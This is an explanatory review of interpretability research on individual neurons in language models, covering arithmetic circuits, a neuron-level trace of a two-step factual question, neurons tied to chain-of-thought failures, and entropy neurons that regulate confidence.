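Researchers still dispute whether the neurons are parts of one coordinated procedure or a loose collection of rules. The clock account lacks evidence for its most important step. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices for $a$ and $b$ go in and that the helix for $a + b$ comes out, but could not isolate the calculation in between. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because of Llama's gated MLP. They suggest that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together. For multiplication and whole-number division, their helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size. Nikankin and colleagues cover all four operators, and some of their rules, such as promoting 1, 2, 7 or 8 in division, don't look like waves. The clock explains addition in GPT-J better, but the evidence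 currently favors the bag of heuristics for Llama 3 and for arithmetic as a whole.

### Beyond one-token answers

All this work on neurons concerns small calculations that a model answers at once, without writing out its working first, so it doesn't show which neurons matter for the steps of a solution. Most of it selects problems that the model gets right, and therefore explains successes better than errors. The largest model studied is Llama 3 70B.

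The restriction to one-token answers may be the most serious. Nikankin and colleagues note that the procedure children learn depends on separating numbers into digits, which Llama 3's tokenizer doesn't do for numbers below 1,000. Models such as Gemma 2 9B have a separate token for each digit and must combine them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several numbers that a model writes out token by token. It describes each position of the answer by the sum of the digits in that column, the carry from the column to its right, and the correct digit. In 47 + 38 + 26, the units add up to 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The tens add up to 9, or 11 with the carry. A model that writes the answer from left to right needs that carry before it has written the units digit.

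*The Shape of Addition* maps the model's internal states and finds them organised around ten anchor points, one for each digit. This is another geometric description, and it concerns whole layers instead of single neurons. It is still unclear whether heuristic neurons like those in Llama 3 also track carries.

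## Two-step factual questions: a circuit traced neuron by neuron

Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model could reach "Austin" by retrieving Texas internally and then looking up its capital, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

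Lindsey and colleagues had already traced this question in one of Anthropic's Claude models and found a separate step for Texas. Their units were features from a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers turned to transcoders and SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to be good units for circuits. Arora and colleagues question this belief in their ICML 2026 paper. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output coordinates instead of its activations, and by selecting neurons with integrated gradients. They changed both, then looked for the Texas step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

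### Integrated gradients and RelP

Both attribution methods can compare a prompt with a counterfactual version of it, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let $v$ be a neuron's activation on the original prompt, $v'$ its activation on the counterfactual, and $\Delta v = v - v'$. With $n$ steps and a measure $m$, the score from integrated gradients is

$$\text{IG}_v = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\ \text{ at }\ v' + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v$$

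RelP uses a single slope, taken in a simplified copy of the model:

$$\text{RelP}_v = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

The simplified copy keeps the attention weights, the number each normalisation step divides by, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ inside SiLU fixed at their values on the current prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the gated MLP's multiplication of two numbers that both depend on the input, and RelP halves the slope there.

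For example, suppose two neurons have activations $a_1$ = 2 and $a_2$ = 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. They feed the two inputs of a later gated neuron, whose activation is the measure, so $m = \text{SiLU}(a_1) \cdot a_2 \approx 5.28$. The scores are:

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × ordinary slope | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 5.46 | 5.28 | 10.74 |
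| RelP | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

RelP fixes the factor at 0.88, so the simplified measure is $0.88 \cdot a_1 \cdot a_2$. Its slope with respect to neuron 1 is 2.64. RelP halves this to 1.32 and multiplies it by the neuron's activation of 2 to get the neuron's score. The two neurons' scores add up to exactly the output. Without the halving, they would add up to twice the output. This error would double at every gated block on the way to the logits, so a path through ten blocks would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024.

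Integrated gradients gives each neuron roughly the full 5.28 because setting either activation to zero would reduce the output to zero. In this example, its score estimates the effect of removing one neuron, while RelP divides the credit between the two. Neither result is wrong, so it is more useful to compare the methods by the circuits their scores lead to. Arora and colleagues used RelP's simplified model only to choose neurons and ran all their tests on the original model.

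RelP's advantage may be limited to small components. On a public benchmark where circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP scored the same on average as an older method that also uses a single gradient.

### Subject–verb agreement

The main comparison uses a grammar test from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who made the case for building circuits from SAE features. It has four types of sentence:

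| Prompt | Correct verb | Counterfactual prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each type, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. They measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and repeated this for circuits of different sizes.

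Using MLP activations reduced circuit size a hundredfold, but circuits selected with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Selecting neurons with RelP closed that gap, and about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for both nearly perfect faithfulness and nearly perfect completeness.

Completeness matters because a faithful circuit can have a backup. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 in the full model and by 0 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.9, its faithfulness is 0.98. If ablating only the circuit reduces the lead to 0.1, the completeness score is 0.03. If the lead falls only to 3, the score is 0.75, which means that other neurons can produce most of the lead without the circuit. The result for Llama therefore rules out a large backup among the remaining neurons, at least for these sentences.

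Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, for example, appears three times in a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries: at the subject, at the preposition and at the last noun. The 200 neurons account only for what the MLP neurons contribute to the choice of verb. The attention heads stay active throughout the test and are still needed to move information about the subject to the end of the sentence.

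The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, used RelP to score each connection, and removed the weakest connections. They needed around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.8, which is too many for a person to read through, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

In Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, activations again gave far smaller circuits than outputs did and nearly matched SAE features. For the smaller model, this held whether the SAE had 16,000 or 65,000 features.

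Most behaviours can't be captured in matched pairs of sentences, so the researchers also selected neurons without the counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline instead of $v'$. Neuron circuits remained small, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. This method is closer to one that would work on ordinary text, but the prompts still came from the same templates, and the measure required knowing which wrong verb to compare with the right one.

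### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 two-step prompts like the one about Dallas and started the chat model's reply with "Answer:". They traced each prompt separately, using the sum of the five highest logits as the measure, and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions.

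This measure is less specific than the one for verbs, because a neuron that raises all five candidates equally can pass the threshold without making Austin more likely than the other four.

The Dallas prompt produced a circuit of 257 neurons. To interpret them, the researchers used descriptions that Choi and colleagues (2024) had generated automatically. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one that best allowed a second model to predict the neuron's activations had won. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups:

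| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Capitals, in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | States and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | For one neuron, words ending in "un" |

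The Texas group represents the hidden intermediate step. The State and Capital groups represent words in the question, and the last two groups push the output towards a capital and towards Austin in particular.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoder features. Arora and colleagues call this striking because both the model and the units were different. But Arora and colleagues set out to replicate that study and chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand, so they knew what to look for. Someone with another theory of the model might have found 23 neurons whose descriptions fit that theory. The boundaries between groups are also loose: the neuron that responds to various places in Texas could just as well belong to the Texas group, which would change which neurons represent the hidden step.

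### Steering the steps

The interventions are stronger evidence than the sorting of neurons into groups. On the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 or 4. For every group except State, at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

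This result suggests that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the city. If the model linked Dallas directly to Austin and the Texas neurons played no part in choosing the answer, suppressing them should leave Austin in first place. If those neurons merely kept the model working in some general way, suppressing them would probably produce an answer that isn't a capital.

This evidence still comes from only one prompt, and the published effects were selected from several multipliers. Multiplying by −4 reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and makes it four times as large. A gated neuron can have unrelated meanings when its activation is positive and when it is negative, which is why Choi and colleagues describe the two signs separately. The intervention may therefore introduce a new signal as well as suppress the old one. The researchers also report no comparison with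 other neurons from the same circuit. A more demanding test would suppress the Texas neurons, activate neurons for California, and check that the answer becomes Sacramento.

The experiment on a single neuron avoids some of these problems. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. None of these multipliers reverses the sign of the neuron's activation, so an opposite meaning can't explain the effect.

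The claim of control is strong because, even without a random comparison, it is hard to believe that many single neurons in a model this size could produce the same specific error. The evidence for the hidden step is weaker. The answer "Texas" shows that the model has the state available when it answers, but a model that linked Dallas directly to Austin could have it available too. Only the Texas group tests whether the state helps to select the capital, and only on one question.

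Experiments with learned features produce the same error. In a demonstration in *The Residual Stream*, the newsletter of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, suppressing a group of "capital" features changes the answer to the Dallas question from Austin to Texas. Because experiments on neurons and learned features agree, the step is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

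### A small circuit can still be hard to read

A circuit of 200 neurons is sparse, but it isn't interpretable if nobody can say what any of them does. The automatic descriptions of neurons are often unhelpful. For example, in the verb circuits, the description of neuron 12056's positive activations concerns the Portuguese word "podem". Arora and colleagues had to read example texts to see that its negative activations track plural subjects in English.

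The problem is clearer in another case study, on sums of two numbers below 100. The researchers chose a property, such as a sum ending in 1, and searched for neurons whose attribution separated sums with that property from the rest. They found good matches for every final digit. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 separates sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. For sums ending in 7, one of the best neurons has a description about years such as 2017 in texts on US presidents. This description hints at the final digit, but readers wouldn't guess from it that the neuron helps with addition.

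The researchers recognised these arithmetic neurons only because they had a hypothesis to test. Nikankin and colleagues had the same advantage with their heuristics. A list of neurons with misleading descriptions would be much less useful for a behaviour nobody understands yet.

Not every step has its own neuron. In another case study, the model had to give the opposite of words such as "hot" and "big" in nine languages. Arora and colleagues found neurons for the language, for the concept and for the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, but none that represented "opposite" across all the prompts. The "say a capital" neuron, which was active on every capitals question, may be unusual.

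Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need better ways to group and describe those neurons. *ADAG* (2026) tackles this problem using the same capitals questions. It describes groups of neurons by both the parts of the input that drive them and the outputs they contribute to, and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise the results. This addresses a weakness of the original descriptions, which cover when a neuron is active but can miss how it affects the answer.

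Judging a method mainly by how few components it needs is also risky. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post about models trained to have few connections, warns that pursuing only small circuits and high task performance can produce misleading explanations. The completeness scores for subject–verb agreement give some protection against this, but the 23 neurons in the Dallas diagram have no such score.

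### The case for learned features

Marks and colleagues prefer SAE features because people have to understand a circuit before they can use it. In their method, SHIFT, a person looks through the features a classifier relies on and removes the ones irrelevant to the task, which makes the classifier work better on new data. This depends on judging each feature separately. If a neuron responds to both a relevant and an irrelevant property, the person can't remove the irrelevant one without also losing the relevant one.

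Arora and colleagues accept that neurons tend to be less interpretable than SAE features, but they argue that learned features have their own problems. One is the error term, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the grammar experiments, an SAE circuit could include the error term as a component, so some of the circuit's faithfulness could come from a part that has no interpretation.

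Features can also split or absorb one another. With a larger dictionary, a feature for Texas might split into separate features for Texan cities, politics and sport, and it isn't obvious which level of detail reflects the model's own computation. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one should cover. A feature for "cities in Texas" might then be active for Houston and El Paso but inactive for Dallas, because Dallas has its own feature. The general feature's label would look right but fail on the prompt in question. Neurons don't have these particular problems because they aren't trained separately from the model.

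In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with learned features across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these "neuron features" made up 58 to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. Training a transcoder doesn't explicitly reward copying neurons, so this is good evidence that many late neurons are natural units. Neuron features also tended to reappear more consistently across training runs than other features did.

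They also replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma 3 4B with versions that kept only the most active neurons at each token. At first, these versions were worse than transcoders at reproducing both the MLP's output and the model's predictions, as Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had reported. After they trained a linear correction for the output, the neuron version matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but it was still worse at reconstructing the MLP's output. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. However, training the correction gives up part of the simplicity that makes neurons attractive.

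Transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each one most. The feature was active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The neurons had still scored very well as detectors, so a unit can pass a detection test without representing the concept. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but much less interpretable over their full range of activations.

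In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the early layers and become common only from about the middle. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, neurons are a good unit for studying the end of the Dallas circuit, where neuron 8079 makes the model more likely to name a capital. They are less clearly suitable for the beginning, which includes both Dallas neurons and one of the two Texas neurons, all in the first seven layers. Learned features may be more useful there, especially for places too specific to have their own neuron.

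## Errors in long chains of reasoning

A model that adds two numbers or names a capital can do all the work before it writes its first token. On harder problems, models do better when they write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. But a longer response gives the model more chances to make a mistake in one step, repeat the same few attempts without progress, or keep working after it has found the answer. Long responses also make neurons harder to study, because each neuron has a separate activation at each of thousands of tokens, and researchers have to decide which activations to compare.

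### Neurons that promote "therefore"

Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, looked for neurons that promote seven concepts: logical connectors, the four arithmetic operations, equality and calculation. For each concept they wrote a short list of seed tokens, such as "add", "sum", "+" and "plus" for addition. They then ran Llama2-7B on 20 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test and recorded the most active neurons in each layer at every generated token. They used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each of these neurons promotes most, and discarded the neuron if fewer than two were seed tokens. For each remaining neuron, they showed GPT-4 the list and asked whether the neuron promotes the concept.

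This search found 113 neurons, more than half of them associated with connectors such as "then" and "therefore". In the plotted example, the connector neurons are most active at the start of sentences and the arithmetic neurons within equations.

To find out why some chain-of-thought prompts work better than others, researchers changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. They counted a neuron as activated at a token if it was among the ten most active in its layer.

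| Worked examples | Accuracy | Activations of the 113 neurons | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.8% | 1,119 | 2.51 |
| Without equations | 12.6% | 842 | 2.29 |
| Without explanatory text | 13.4% | 783 | 2.62 |
| Addition only | 13.3% | 1,350 | 2.65 |
| Wrong results (21 − 15 = 1) | 16.5% | 1,139 | 2.47 |
| Names as results (21 − 15 = Dawson) | 7.6% | 1,087 | 2.50 |

Rai and Yao conclude that equations and text help because they activate reasoning neurons. But they counted activations while the model read the prompt, and a prompt without equations has fewer symbols for arithmetic neurons to respond to. Their other results don't fit a simple link between activation and accuracy. Examples with only addition produced the most activations but lower accuracy, which they attribute to a bias towards addition. Using names as the results of equations cut accuracy by more than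 half but left the activations almost unchanged. Given these examples and a problem about a woman who has 16 eggs and eats three, the model wrote "16 - 3 = Dylan eggs left", which keeps the form of a solution without the arithmetic. Rai and Yao describe the neurons' activation as necessary but not sufficient for reasoning.

The study also tested four instructions without worked examples, such as "Break this down". Accuracy correlated with the neurons' average activation but not with the number of reasoning words in the output. The neurons might therefore track more than vocabulary, but four data points are too few to show this.

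The evidence that the reasoning neurons are necessary comes from adding random noise to their value vectors. This cut accuracy from 16.8% to 4.5%, while noise in an equal number of random neurons cut it to 11.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a neuron's activation scales the noise along with the value vector, and the random neurons had an average activation of only 1.15 on the complete prompt. The noise was probably about twice as strong in the reasoning neurons. The test was uninformative in Llama3-8B, where noise in just 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45% to under 2%.

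### Three failures, three patterns of activity

Reasoning models now solve more than 90% of GSM8K problems, so recent studies use harder tests and much longer chains. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, studied six such models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They divide each chain into steps at the blank lines and look for three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Tokens used to select neurons | Where most of the neurons are | Activity |
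|---|---|---|---|
| Error within a step | The faulty step | MLP block | Sharp spikes |
| Oscillation or stagnation between steps | The opening steps of repeated attempts | Attention heads | Regular waves |
| Overthinking a whole problem | The first few steps | MLP block | Collapses quickly on easy problems, persists on hard ones |

The study counts whole attention heads among its "neurons", all of which come from the middle layer. It uses an attribution method called DePass to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the logit of the generated token, and keeps only those that rank near the top at every token in the chosen stretch.

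A weakness of this selection step is that it uses only a neuron's influence during a failure, without subtracting its influence the rest of the time. A neuron that is influential on nearly all text, like those Arora and colleagues excluded from their circuits, would easily be selected.

GPT-5 checks each new reasoning step. When it detects a failure, the researchers return to the previous step and sample again to get matched good and bad continuations to compare. For overthinking, they compare two questions of very different difficulty.

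To turn the patterns into numbers, they take the size of a neuron's activation at each token, subtract the average and apply a Fourier transform, which splits the sequence into waves of different frequencies. If $p_f$ is the share of the total power at frequency $f$, and there are $N$ frequencies, the spectral entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{f} p_f \log p_f$$

It is 0 when one frequency has all the power and 1 when the power is spread evenly. Take two neurons over eight tokens:

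| Activations | Share of the strongest frequency | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both neurons have an average activation of 1, so comparing averages would not show the difference between a spike and a wave. For each kind of failure, a small classifier network uses measures like these to predict whether the failure is happening.

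### From detection to correction

When a classifier detects a step error or an oscillation, the program inserts a special token into the model's output. Dong, Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on solutions in which GPT-5 rewrote a step to contain a failure. In these solutions, the failure is followed by the token, a diagnosis and a correction, so the token prompts the model to look for a mistake and fix it. If the problem is overthinking, the program instead inserts the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking", which needs no training.

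The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with the average number of tokens in brackets. DAPO and S-GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, and S-GRPO trains models to stop early.

| Model | Unmodified | DAPO | S-GRPO | NeuReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% (11,548) | 34.4% (12,399) | 31.1% (5,426) | 36.7% (6,076) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.8% (8,909) | 53.3% (9,054) | 48.9% (5,896) | 52.2% (5,907) |
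| Qwen3-32B | 68.9% (11,589) | 72.2% (12,403) | 71.1% (6,389) | 73.3% (6,308) |

Across all models and tests, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 7.8 percentage points over the unmodified model, with 20 to 63% fewer tokens. The headline gain of "up to 27.0%" is the relative increase in the first row, where 7.8 points mean solving about two more of the competition's 30 problems. The reduction in length is more impressive, because DAPO uses about twice as many tokens for similar accuracy.

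Removing the classifiers one at a time shows what each contributes. On the MATH500 test, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the full system scored 96.3% using 1,318 tokens. Without the step-error classifier, accuracy dropped to 94.5%. Without the overthinking classifier, accuracy was still 95.8%, but length rose to 2,389 tokens, about the same as the unmodified model's 2,337. The fine-tuned model with no classifiers scored 93.5%, barely above the unmodified model's 93.3%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

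Dong, Jiang and colleagues describe the system as explainable and controllable, and say that the selected neurons contribute to the failures. But the system only reads activations and then adds text, so the results support claims about detection but not control. The ablations also don't show that these neurons are needed. It would be useful to compare the system with one that inserts the same tokens equally often at random points, or with a classifier that reads random neurons or only the text. If inserting the tokens at random points worked nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to the corrections that the model learned from GPT-5.

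### Neurons in reasoning models and their siblings

Another way to look for reasoning neurons is to compare a reasoning model with a related model that hasn't had the same training. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL, which reasons at length, with the Instruct version, which answers more directly. Because the two versions' neurons match up, the researchers could copy a neuron from one to the other. However, this compares two post-trained versions of a model, not a reasoning model with its pre-trained base.

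One study chose neurons by when they first become active in a chain. The researchers divided each chain into blocks of 32 tokens and counted the neurons in each block that had not been active before. A statistical model then labelled stretches with many new neurons as exploration and the others as exploitation. Human annotators agreed with 90% of the labels. A neuron that first becomes active during exploration gets a positive weight if its group is used more than usual in the exploitation that follows, and a negative weight if the group is mostly dropped.

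Chen and colleagues copied the input weights and value vectors of one group of neurons from the Thinking model into the Instruct model. Copying the positive group raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Copying the negative group lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.7 points, respectively.

This is better evidence than a comparison with random neurons, because both groups come from the Thinking model and are active while it reasons. It supports a control claim, and also a localisation claim if the groups were of similar size and training had changed their weights by similar amounts. It doesn't show whether the copied neurons improve the reasoning itself or just make the Instruct model write longer answers. The second possibility is realistic because answer length alone predicts accuracy well in the same study. Across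 20 comparisons of related models, a score based on these neurons had an average correlation of 0.78 with accuracy, compared with 0.74 for answer length. The neuron score was clearly better at picking the best model, though. The model it picked was on average 2.7 points below the best available, compared with 6.2 for length.

The same study compared 19 models that blend the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B to different degrees. Accuracy was highest at around 12 exploration phases per answer and fell with fewer or more. The study's proposed explanation for overthinking is that the extra phases in an overlong answer activate new neurons whose contribution the model then doesn't use.

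Most other comparisons use directions, which are patterns across many coordinates of a model's activations. Researchers steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models with directions for different reasoning behaviours and used a classifier to decide when to apply each one. Across nine pairs of base and reasoning models, steering closed about 76% of the performance gap between them when the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning alone, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's chains. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Four of the six models in *NeuReasoner* are of the imitation type, so we may learn little from their neurons about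 models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies on steering directions, SAE features, probes and attention heads to explain how reasoning models work, and includes hardly anything on individual MLP neurons. On overthinking, it cites work that found separate directions for carrying out a step, reflecting on it and switching to another approach. Steering the model towards carrying out steps reduced excessive deliberation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also uses learned features to compare a reasoning model with its base model. Neuron-level explanations of long reasoning therefore rest on a handful of studies, while explanations based on directions have much more support.

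### Reasoning, wording or difficulty

A neuron that predicts failure might only be responding to difficulty, since models fail more often on hard problems. *NeuReasoner* compares an easy question with a hard one, so its overthinking neurons might also only be responding to difficulty. This comparison is good enough for deciding when to stop early, but it doesn't show that the neurons cause the overthinking.

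Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this problem. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains per question and averaged each neuron's activation separately over the correct and incorrect chains. They kept neurons whose average was positive for one group and negative for the other, then selected those with the largest difference. When the model generated new answers, they pushed these neurons towards their values in correct chains, but only if a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail.

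Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. Each gain is consistent with only three more correct answers, out of 23 problems for 2024 and 22 for 2025. Qwen3-4B's improvement from 68.7% to 76.7% on a larger set of AIME problems is more convincing. Pushing random neurons lowered accuracy. Neurons found on AIME also helped with programming, so they aren't specific to mathematics.

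These results support a control claim. The same-question comparison makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but wording is harder to rule out. Hu and colleagues report that wrong answers often have longer chains than right ones, so they may also contain more false starts and expressions of doubt. A neuron that responds to "wait" would then activate differently in the two groups. Changing its activation might raise accuracy by keeping the model from abandoning a good approach, even though the neuron does none of the mathematics.

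Rai and Yao came close to testing this when they used prompts with wrong results. Replacing "21 − 15 = 6" with "21 − 15 = 1" left the wording intact and barely changed the neurons' activations, which suggests the neurons respond to the presence of arithmetic and not to whether it is correct.

A cleaner test of neurons that supposedly signal errors would use three versions of the same chain: one with "16 − 3 = 13", one with "16 − 3 = 12", and one with "Wait, 16 − 3 = 13". Neurons that detect the mistake should respond to the second version but not the third. To test whether they also carry the result used in later steps, a researcher could patch their activations from the first version into the second. If the next step subtracts 4 and the model gives 9 instead of 8, even though the text still says 12, the neurons carry the number. If the model only adds "wait" and checks its work, they affect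 how it proceeds. For either conclusion to hold, patching equally active neurons from the same layers must not have the same effect.

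## Neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence

A model can give the same top-ranked next token a probability of 95% or 40%. Some neurons in the last layer strongly affect that probability but have little effect on which token ranks first. Earlier researchers had found such neurons in GPT-2 and called them entropy neurons, but did not know how they worked. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained the mechanism and described a second group, token frequency neurons. Most later work builds on this study.

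Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It has the same formula as spectral entropy, but without the division by $\log N$ and with token probabilities $p_i$ in place of shares of power:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens, using natural logarithms:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Terms of the sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.08 | 0.38 |
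| Unsure | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.37 + 0.37 + 0.35 | 1.08 |

The maximum entropy for three tokens is log 3, or about 1.10. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct, so a model can have low entropy and be wrong.

### Writing where the output matrix doesn't look

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns a residual stream with 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues split the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and calculated how strongly the matrix amplifies each. For about a dozen, the amplification is close to zero, so these directions barely affect any logit, even though the matrix has far more outputs than inputs. The researchers call these directions the effective null space, and the value vectors of entropy neurons lie almost entirely inside it.

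These value vectors are also unusually long. Training normally includes weight decay, which shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss, so a long vector with no effect should have shrunk.

The effect comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size just before the unembedding. A large contribution in a direction the unembedding ignores still increases that size, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream.

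Take a stream with three coordinates and a normalisation that divides by the root mean square, as Llama's does. Token A's logit is 3 times the first normalised coordinate, B's is 3 times the second, and C's is −3 times the second. The third coordinate affects no logit. An entropy neuron with an activation of 1 and the value vector (0, 0, 7) then has this effect:

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
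|---|---|---|
| Stream | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 8) |
| Divisor | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| Logits of A, B, C | 4.54, 2.27, −2.27 | 2.27, 1.13, −1.13 |
| Probabilities | 91%, 9%, 0.1% | 74%, 24%, 2% |
| Entropy | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The neuron halves every logit, so their order doesn't change. Setting the sampling temperature, which divides all the logits, to 2 has the same effect. In a real model the order can change slightly, because the matrix doesn't ignore the null space completely and some models add a constant offset after normalising.

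Lower confidence can reduce the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The neuron raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.30 if A is correct, but cuts it from 6.90 to 3.71 if C is correct. If only A or C could come next, the neuron would lower the average loss whenever A was correct less than about 94% of the time.

Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer behaves like a hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation to its average value, the loss fell a little on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose sharply on some where it was confident but wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the loss from that mistake.

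### Separating the two routes

To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues looked for long value vectors that don't favour particular tokens. If $w_t$ is token $t$'s row in the unembedding matrix and $v$ is the neuron's value vector, they calculated

$$\text{LogitVar}(v) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t \cdot v}{\lVert w_t \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so low variance in a neuron's effect across logits means a weak direct effect. The selected neurons' weak direct effect is therefore unsurprising, but whether they had a strong indirect effect still needed testing.

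For each neuron, the researchers used mean ablation and measured the absolute change in loss, which they call the total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect (DE). The share that depends on normalisation is

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

In the toy example, removing the neuron with the divisor fixed leaves all three logits unchanged, so DE is 0 and the share is 1. In GPT-2 Small, TE and DE were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but TE was much larger for six entropy neurons. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the two ablations differ only in the divisor. However, the share isn't a true percentage, because both effects are averages of absolute changes. If the two routes change the loss in opposite directions, DE can exceed TE, which makes the share negative.

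Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For the strongest of these neurons, the share was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

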